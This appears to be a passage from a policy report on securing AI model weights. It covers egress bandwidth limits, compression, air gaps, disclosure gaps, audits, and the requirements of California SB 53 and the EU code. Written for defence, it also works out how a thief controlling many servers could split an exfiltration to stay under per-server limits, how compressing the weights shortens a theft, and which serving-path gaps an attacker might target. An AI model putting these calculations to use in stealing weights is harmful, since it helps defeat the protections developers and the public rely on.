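| Outgoing rate | Where that rate might apply | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | A fast connection with no limit | 13 minutes |
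| 20 MB a second | The answers from 1,000 servers | 14 hours |
| 1 MB a second | A strict limit on a small environment | 11.6 days |
| 20 kB a second | The answers from one server | 580 days |

A company with a thousand of these servers couldn't put them all behind a shared limit of 1 MB a second, because their answers alone take up 20 MB a second. With a limit that high, a thief who used all of it could copy the weights out in 14 hours.

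The company could instead limit each server separately. Suppose it allows each one 40 kB a second, twice the usual amount, to leave room for busy periods. A thief who controlled one server and used only its spare capacity would need 580 days to copy the file out. If the thief controlled all 1,000 servers, each server could send a different gigabyte of the file, and the theft would again take 14 hours, without any server exceeding its limit or any customer waiting longer for an answer.

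Total traffic would double during those 14 hours. Staff could easily detect this if they were watching the total, but they might miss it if they only checked each server against its own limit. A per-server limit therefore helps against a thief who controls a few machines, but the company also has to add up the traffic leaving all its servers, over days as well as minutes.

### Where to put the limit

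The company can't strictly limit the transfer rate between its servers and the storage that holds the weights, because a new server has to load the whole model before it can answer anyone. At 1 MB a second, loading would take 11.6 days. The limit has to surround the storage and the servers together, so a thief inside that boundary could still copy the weights from one machine to another at full speed.

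Developers sometimes have to move weights across the boundary for legitimate reasons. According to Anthropic's February report, Claude Opus 4.6 was available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. To supply several clouds, a developer has to move terabytes of weights between environments, and it may need to make an exception to its limits on outgoing data each time. An attacker who could imitate one of these transfers would avoid those limits. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard deals with this by having staff carry the data for large transfers on encrypted drives.

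In June 2025, Anthropic said it might add "an additional layer" of bandwidth limits to servers that hold unencrypted weights, as part of its trusted loader design. The word "additional" suggests that its existing limits applied at the edge of a larger environment. A limit at the loader would be much harder to avoid, because everything that came from the decrypted weights would have to pass through it. Anthropic said it might need this limit as models became more capable, but did not commit to building it.

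### Estimates from real traffic

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text compression can help secure model weights*, give rough estimates of 1 TB for the text OpenAI produces in a day and 1 TB for the size of a frontier model. At those figures, a limit set at the level of normal traffic would delay a thief by only about a day. A reader of their post estimated 1 to 10 TB of text per data centre per day and 1 to 10 TB for a model, which puts the delay between a few hours and ten days.

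In its February report, Anthropic refers to "multi-terabyte model weights", so 1 TB may be too low for its largest models. For a 3 TB model, the times in the table above would be three times as long.

Another reader objected that a thief couldn't use OpenAI's entire allowance for a day without anyone noticing, because every customer's request would fail. Rinberg and colleagues concede this in their post. How much a thief could take depends on how much spare capacity the company leaves for busy periods and how long its staff would take to respond to an obvious attack. If the full allowance is 1 TB a day, as estimated, a thief who could safely use a tenth of it would need about ten days to take 1 TB.

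Rinberg and colleagues see the limit mainly as a way to give the company more time to respond to a theft. Monitoring is of little use if a thief can take the whole model before anyone responds, but much more useful if the theft takes days. The company must also be willing to cut off a suspicious connection, even if this interrupts a paying customer's service.

### Compressing the answers

A company could lower its limit on outgoing data if its answers took up less space. Rinberg and colleagues tested ways to compress the text before it leaves the machine and restore it after it arrives. Common compression software reduces text from Wikipedia to about 33 percent of its original size. A method that uses a language model to predict each token reaches about 10 percent, because a token that the model rated as likely takes very little data to record.

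On real conversations between users and chatbots, a small general model compressed the text to 18 percent of its original size. Versions adapted to particular subjects reached about 9 percent. If a company could compress all its answers to a tenth of their size, it could cut its limit on outgoing data to a tenth, and a theft of the weights that would have taken one day would take ten.

The researchers also tried methods that don't preserve the exact wording. When they asked the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible, maths and coding answers shrank to about 3 percent of their original size. In a more extreme version, a small model attempts a problem and asks a large model ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits of answers have to cross the boundary. This recovered between 23 and 72 percent of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests, but only 7 to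 38 percent on harder ones. The researchers say the method isn't ready for production.

A thief can also compress the weights before copying them out. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (Brown and Mazeika) reports up to 16-fold compression with little loss of quality, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) continues this work. That much compression would shrink the illustrative 1 TB model to 62.5 GB, and the limit of 1 MB a second would then delay the thief by about 17 hours instead of 11.6 days. The times in the table are therefore best treated as upper bounds.

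Limits on outgoing data can be tighter for a model with few users, because it sends fewer answers. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is available only by invitation, but according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report, it has the same weights as Fable 5 and differs in its safeguards against misuse. A very low limit on the Mythos servers would do little to protect those weights if the busier Fable servers had a looser limit.

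### RAND's advice and Google's default block

RAND recommends stricter output limits at higher security levels. Its options at SL3 include an offline room and a cap on total output. This cap is stronger than a limit on speed because researchers who can never take out more than 100 GB can't get a 1 TB model, however long they wait. A public service can't set such a cap because it has to keep sending answers.

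At SL4, RAND wants simple hardware on each connection to enforce the limit. An attacker who stole an administrator's password could not raise this limit remotely, though they might be able to raise one set in software. At SL5, the network is offline except for production.

RAND advises passing weights through fewer and simpler connections as attackers become more capable, and treats bandwidth limits and offline networks as parts of that progression. Anthropic's 2025 description of its controls as network restrictions doesn't show whether hardware enforces any of them.

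Google's Private AI Compute blocks outgoing data by default, which is closer to OpenAI's rule than to a bandwidth limit. Google doesn't expect the block to stop a malicious program, so it is weak evidence about how hard it would be to send Gemini's weights out of an ordinary server.

### Whether the controls cover production and have tightened

By February 2026, Anthropic no longer called its egress bandwidth controls "preliminary". It listed them first among ten notable protections for weights and said they made large-scale theft "more time-consuming and detectable". This suggests the controls had matured since May 2025, but the claim is weaker than Anthropic's original hope of making it very difficult to steal weights before being detected. Anthropic also didn't publish the bandwidth limits, so outsiders can't tell whether it had lowered them.

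Anthropic says its bandwidth limits apply to "sensitive environments". The limits protect the weights of models that Anthropic serves to the public, so some of these environments probably include inference servers. The same limits may not apply in every cloud, however. When Anthropic gave examples in 2025 of the controls its hosting partners must have, it did not mention bandwidth limits, although the list was not exhaustive.

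OpenAI's position on production is less clear. The network controls it described in August 2026 were for research, and its governance framework lists restrictions on outgoing data only for "unreleased" weights, a term the framework does not define.

In its security statement for OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI says that a security framework covers every deployment of its models. It mentions hardware-backed security and a "zero-trust architecture", a design in which no machine is trusted just because it is on the internal network. The phrase doesn't establish that OpenAI uses an allowlist on its production servers, though one would fit that approach well.

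### Do the weights need an air gap?

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to disagree about air gaps. In 2024, OpenAI called the term "air gap" underspecified because AI services need connections, and it preferred more flexible isolation. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights and other key assets on air-gapped networks. It said its bandwidth limits were a step in that direction and would help it prepare.

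Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety plans, includes a project from February 2026 to simulate a highly secure research environment on a very small scale. The environment would have isolated networks, with "green lines" for limited remote connections. Anthropic set a deadline of 15 May for a list of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, then moved it to 30 September so that staff could work on broader security improvements.

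When Anthropic moved the deadline, it also said that initial discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years, when powerful AI might be developed.

Anthropic was more optimistic by 19 October. In an update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals, it said it had built prototype environments and run work in them to measure how much they reduced productivity. It had begun to put some of the necessary controls into production, and it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It had given less attention to physical security, but it added data centre security to its goals because it was building more of its own data centres.

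Anthropic doesn't explain how isolated these inference systems will be. If they answer requests from the public, they must have some connection to the outside, and "air gap" would be a misleading name. OpenAI made essentially the same objection to the term. With its green lines, Anthropic also acknowledges that staff would need limited access from outside, so the two companies' positions may be closer than their wording suggests.

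Serving may also be easier to isolate than research. An inference server mainly needs to receive prompts and return answers, while researchers regularly need new software, new data and access to many other systems. This could explain why Anthropic was sceptical in May but planned isolated inference in October, though the company doesn't give this reason. OpenAI has also moved towards isolating research, by training frontier models without live internet access.

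A model can run without the public internet if its users are on the same isolated network. Google sells a version of Gemini for this purpose. Anthropic's February report describes Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work that run in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users need a security clearance and must work from accredited networks. Anthropic said it did not monitor their use of the models. It gave no reason, but a network that makes it hard to send weights out can also make it hard to send usage records to the developer. Only the customer or the cloud provider may then be able to notice a slow theft of the weights.

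## What do the descriptions leave out, and what can an outsider check?

The agencies that use Claude Gov may be able to monitor the network it runs on. Everyone else has to judge the servers' security from what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish, and they say little about several places where a thief might reach the model weights.

### Gaps along the serving path

In this table, "no account" means that the company's security documents don't explain the point. The company may still have good protection there.

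| Part of the serving path | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between accelerators | No account | Outside the design paper's scope | Exempts some unnamed high-performance traffic from encryption |
| Software that schedules and restarts servers | Kubernetes on research clusters; no account for production | No account | Explains Borg's checks in general, but not for Gemini |
| Memory dumps and debugging | No account | Debugging off in the planned loader; no account for current servers | Crash dumps off in Private AI Compute; no account for other Gemini servers |
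| Number of weight copies | No account | Restricts storage locations; no number | No account |
| Limits on outgoing data | Allowlist on research clusters; no rates | Bandwidth limits in operation; no rates | Blocks traffic by default in Private AI Compute; no rates |
| Share of servers covered | Allows exceptions; no figures | Had exceptions in 2025; no figures | Lets some services opt out of code checks; no figures |

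Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper leaves out the links, such as NVLink and InfiniBand, that accelerators sharing a large model use to pass results to one another. An eavesdropper on these links would mostly see results rather than weights, but someone who recorded enough of an accelerator's inputs and outputs might be able to calculate the weights it holds.

The scheduling software assigns each new copy of a model to a machine. An attacker who controlled it could start a copy on a machine with weaker protection, so they might not need to break into an existing server. Attested key release would make this much harder, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that it uses the technique in production.

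If a program on an inference server crashes, the memory dump could contain decrypted weights. Running an enclave in debug mode can also expose them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that if an enclave can decrypt weights in that mode, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the TEE too. This is likely because a key service that releases keys to a debug-mode enclave isn't checking attestations properly.

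The number of copies affects how much one mistake would expose. Anthropic lists restricted storage locations among its cloud security measures, so it evidently controls where copies go, but it doesn't say how many copies exist or how many share a key. The share of servers that a control covers matters for a similar reason. In a fleet of 10,000 servers, a control that covers 99 percent leaves 100 without it, which a thief could target.

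RAND has no model servers of its own to describe, but its account also has gaps. It leaves unsolved the problem of how to copy weights between devices at SL5, and its online table omits limits on outgoing data.

### Withheld, out of scope or simply missing

The companies leave things out for different reasons. OpenAI says it intentionally withholds details of how it detects intruders on its research clusters, so a reader knows that OpenAI claims to have these controls.

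Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit the scope of their paper and say that their list of threats is not a comprehensive security review. They did not set out to discuss accelerator links, so readers can't infer anything about Anthropic's servers from that omission.

Anthropic says it summarised most of the measures in its ASL-3 report to save space and because security professionals already know them. It explains only four of more than 100 new controls in any detail.

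Most of the gaps in the table have no stated reason, and they are not evidence that a control is absent. OpenAI calls the list in its governance framework non-exhaustive, and Anthropic says its own table leaves out some controls. A company may also see no point in mentioning a control that every competent cloud customer uses.

A company's failure to mention a security measure is stronger evidence that it lacks the measure if it was answering a specific question. If a regulator asks for seven measures and the company describes three, there is more reason to doubt that it has the other four than if no one had asked for them.

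### The case for secrecy

Some controls stop working once attackers know the details. Anthropic says that it uses honeypots, which are decoys such as fake files or accounts that honest employees have no reason to touch. Disclosing this does little harm and might deter thieves, but publishing the honeypots' locations would make them useless. Alert thresholds also need to stay secret, because a thief who knew that staff investigate when traffic doubles could avoid an investigation by keeping the increase to 50 percent.

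Secrecy can also protect people. With a public list of the engineers who approve access to weights, a foreign agency would know whom to bribe or threaten. Some information also belongs partly to other companies, as Anthropic's deputy security chief suggested when he declined to discuss particular cloud partnerships.

Keeping these details secret may help most at the middle levels of RAND's scale, where the companies' stated aims mostly lie. The usual objection is that a foreign intelligence agency could discover the details anyway, perhaps by recruiting an employee, and this is probably true of many of them. But a criminal gang has fewer ways to find out, and criminal gangs are among the attackers that ASL-3 is supposed to stop.

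### The case for disclosure

Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should remain secure even if attackers know everything about it except the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic apply it to the program that loads the weights. They assume that attackers can read the program's source code, and they want every party that depends on the program to be able to audit that code. One option they give is to publish it.

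Publishing the design of a loader that meets this standard would do little to weaken its security. If a company can't describe its design because an attacker would immediately see a way in, it is hiding a weakness that outside experts might have helped to fix.

Disclosure also helps people who would be harmed by a theft but have no contract with the developer. If a gang stole a model that could help it make a biological weapon, most of the victims would not be customers. California's legislature concluded that voluntary reporting was not consistent and sufficient across all developers, according to the text of the state's law in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Disclosure can also help other developers, which OpenAI gave as a reason for describing its research clusters.

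Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, applies better to barriers than to detection methods. An attacker can't get the key just by knowing how attested key release works, but can use knowledge of what triggers an alert to avoid triggering it. OpenAI's 2024 approach of describing its barriers and withholding its detection methods was therefore sensible.

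### Facts that would cost little to publish

A company could answer many of the open questions without explaining how to attack it. It could publish:

- whether each control covers production servers, research clusters or both
- which cloud providers' machines it covers, and since when
- roughly how many people can request access to the weights
- whether hardware or only software enforces the egress limit
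- the minimum time that copying out the weights would take at that limit
- who audited the controls, when, and which systems they examined

If a company said that stealing a 1 TB model would take at least ten days, a thief could calculate that the data transfer limit was at most about 1.2 MB a second. The thief still wouldn't know how much traffic would raise an alarm, which would be more useful to them.

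The share of servers covered is harder to publish safely. If a company published a figure of 80 percent, a thief would know that one server in five was not covered and could look for those. A company could wait to publish until its figure was close to 100 percent, but once its competitors had published theirs, the delay would suggest that its own was low.

Anthropic has published one number of this general kind. In its ASL-3 standard, it expected 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security, and in May 2025 the figure was 5.2 percent, including "security-adjacent roles". Readers can learn little about the servers from this figure, but they can compare it with what Anthropic expected, and it seems unlikely to help a thief.

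### Certificates, tests and audits

OpenAI and Anthropic both cite outside checks on their security. These checks examine different things, and most of the results stay private.

| Check | What it examines | Who normally sees the result | Does it cover weight-holding nodes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the controls a company describes worked over a period | The company, and customers who agree to keep it confidential | Only if the audited system includes them |
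| ISO 27001 | Whether the company manages security risks systematically | The certificate is easy to obtain; the audit report stays private | Only if the certificate's scope includes them |
| Penetration test | Whether hired attackers can break in | The company | Uncertain for production |
| Commissioned audit | Whatever the company and the auditor agree | The company, and the public if it publishes the report | Depends on the agreement |
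| Reproducible build | Whether a program matches its source code | Anyone who has the source code | Only the program, not the machine |
| Public attestation log | Whether machines started approved software | Anyone, if the log is complete and open | Only the machines in the log |

OpenAI says it has SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification. Anthropic has both, along with ISO 42001, which covers the management of AI systems, and CSA STAR Level 2, a cloud security certification.

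These certificates are worth having. A company with no working system for removing former employees' accounts, for example, might struggle to pass a SOC 2 audit. But the company defines the system that the auditors examine, and neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 sets a maximum rate at which model weights may leave a network, so a company could pass both with no bandwidth limit.

In 2024, OpenAI called the protection of weights a "bespoke" security problem and said any compliance framework for it would need some customisation. It was then considering combining existing standards with controls written specifically for AI. OpenAI now says audits and certification help validate its security controls, but it doesn't say whether the audits and certification cover the inference servers.

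A penetration test can reveal more than a design review because the testers look for mistakes in a real system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a file that lists the services an enclave may contact. Engineers might forget to shorten the list when they update the enclave's software. A tester inside the system might quickly find this mistake, which a design reviewer could easily miss.

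OpenAI says that a "leading third-party security consultancy" tested its research environment, but doesn't name the firm or give the results. Anthropic says it regularly hires outsiders to look for weaknesses that could compromise its protection of weights. It says earlier audits of its ASL-3 design led to important suggestions, but not what they were. Neither company says how far the testers got.

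NCC Group's public reviews of Amazon's Nitro System and Google's Private AI Compute are better evidence because readers can see what the consultants examined. They also suggest that a company can publish a fairly detailed security assessment without giving away its defences. OpenAI and Anthropic cite no such public review of the machines that hold their weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders have difficulty checking a cloud provider's limits on its own staff.

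### What published code and logs could prove

Outsiders could in principle check some claims without relying on an auditor. Suppose Anthropic published the source code of its trusted loader and a list of the hashes that its key server accepts. Anyone could then build the loader, compute its hash, and check that it was the only hash on the list. A public log of signed attestations would show that real machines had started that loader.

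This would be strong evidence about the machines in the log if nobody had forged the attestations, but it couldn't rule out a copy of the weights somewhere else. For example, Anthropic could run 1,000 servers with valid attestations and still have an unencrypted copy on a research machine that never sent one.

To rule that out, an auditor would need a list of every copy and a way to test whether the list was complete, perhaps by comparing it with storage and network records. The auditor would have to do this inside the company.

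There is also no obvious outsider to check how weights are protected. When a company promises to protect prompts, the user's phone can check the server and withhold the prompt if the check fails. The weights belong to the developer, so the developer's own key service does the checking, and the public has no part in it. Anthropic's idea of letting other organisations run key servers could change this, because Anthropic's machines might then be unable to load a model until an outsider had approved the code.

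### What California requires

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its main disclosure duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that includes their approach to securing "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders.

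The Act doesn't list the controls a developer must have. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A company might therefore meet the requirement by writing "we restrict outgoing traffic", which would tell readers very little.

Developers may remove details from the published framework to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, among other reasons. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This description tells readers that something is missing, but a company can avoid explaining a redaction by never putting the detail in its framework.

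The Act also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, reports civil penalties of up to $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for these rules.

This prohibition gives the published claims more weight than those in an ordinary blog post, but it may also encourage companies to be vague. An investigator could disprove a claim that 95 percent of servers have a bandwidth limit much more easily than a claim that a company uses "layered controls".

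Developers must report critical safety incidents, but theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer would not have to report a theft under that rule if the thief had copied the model but not yet used it to hurt anyone. The public can't request the reports that developers do make, although from 2027 the state will publish anonymised summaries.

### What the EU code requires

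The European Union's code of practice is much more specific. It is voluntary, and developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying rules, including by requesting information, getting access to models and ordering recalls.

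The code, published in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers that sign it to define a "Security Goal" naming the attackers they intend to stop. Those attackers must include insiders, as well as outside groups about as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and substantial existing infrastructure. Developers must then tell the EU's AI Office, which oversees the code, what all their security measures are and how they meet the goal. The code gives RAND's report on weights as an example of guidance developers can compare themselves with.

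OpenAI's governance framework, which serves as its public summary under the code, doesn't name any class of outside attacker. If OpenAI follows the code, the AI Office should have a document that does.

The code also helps settle what OpenAI means by "unreleased" weights. California's Act uses the same word without defining it, but the code requires developers to protect a model until its weights are available for download or securely deleted. A model available to the public only through an API therefore still needs protection. OpenAI wrote its framework to meet both sets of rules, so its list probably applies to the weights behind ChatGPT.

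The headings in that list closely follow those in the code's appendix, which makes the two easy to compare.

| Measure in the code | OpenAI's public framework |
|---|---|
| Encrypt weights in storage and in transit | Included |
| Store the keys on a TPM | Not mentioned |
| Keep an internal registry of every place that holds weights | Not mentioned |
| Decrypt weights only into memory that doesn't keep data permanently | Not mentioned |
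| Use confidential computing, "as appropriate" | Not mentioned |
| Harden interfaces, for example by limiting output rates | Says that access is rate limited; gives no rate |
| Restrict physical access and inspect sites | Included |

OpenAI's silence on these measures is more informative than its silence elsewhere because it was working from a list that included them. These measures also matter most while a model is running. For instance, a rule about non-permanent memory would forbid a server from writing decrypted weights to disk in a crash dump.

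The omissions don't prove that OpenAI lacks these protections. The code allows companies to remove sensitive details from their public summaries. It also allows them to use different measures with the same purpose, but they must justify those measures to the AI Office. The words "as appropriate" also allow a company to decide against confidential computing.

Companies must give the AI Office their security information without redactions, unless national security law requires redactions. The public gets only a high-level summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved. The office could therefore learn of a theft that California's injury rule doesn't cover.

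The code does not guarantee an independent check of the machines. It requires regular outside security reviews only if a developer's "internal expertise is inadequate", and a large AI company is unlikely to say that about itself. If a review takes place, the developer must give the AI Office any available report, subject to confidentiality agreements. Without such a report, the office may still have a much fuller description than the public does, but the company will have written it.

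### Outside assessments of the policies

Independent assessors have the same difficulty and usually have less information. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomed Google's new security level 2+, especially its measures against insiders. But it found that Google still relied on its own judgement, with limited external accountability. Google says it may involve outsiders "as needed" but does not explain when, or what information they would receive.

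The author also criticised Google for not saying who makes which decisions or who can block a release. The author judged Anthropic better on outside scrutiny because it has promised external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

This assesses a policy, not information security itself. The author could judge whether level 2+ was a better target than level 2, but not whether the machines that run Gemini meet it. Any rating based only on published documents has the same weakness. It can also rank companies wrongly, because a developer that describes ten ordinary controls may score higher than one that keeps twenty good ones secret.
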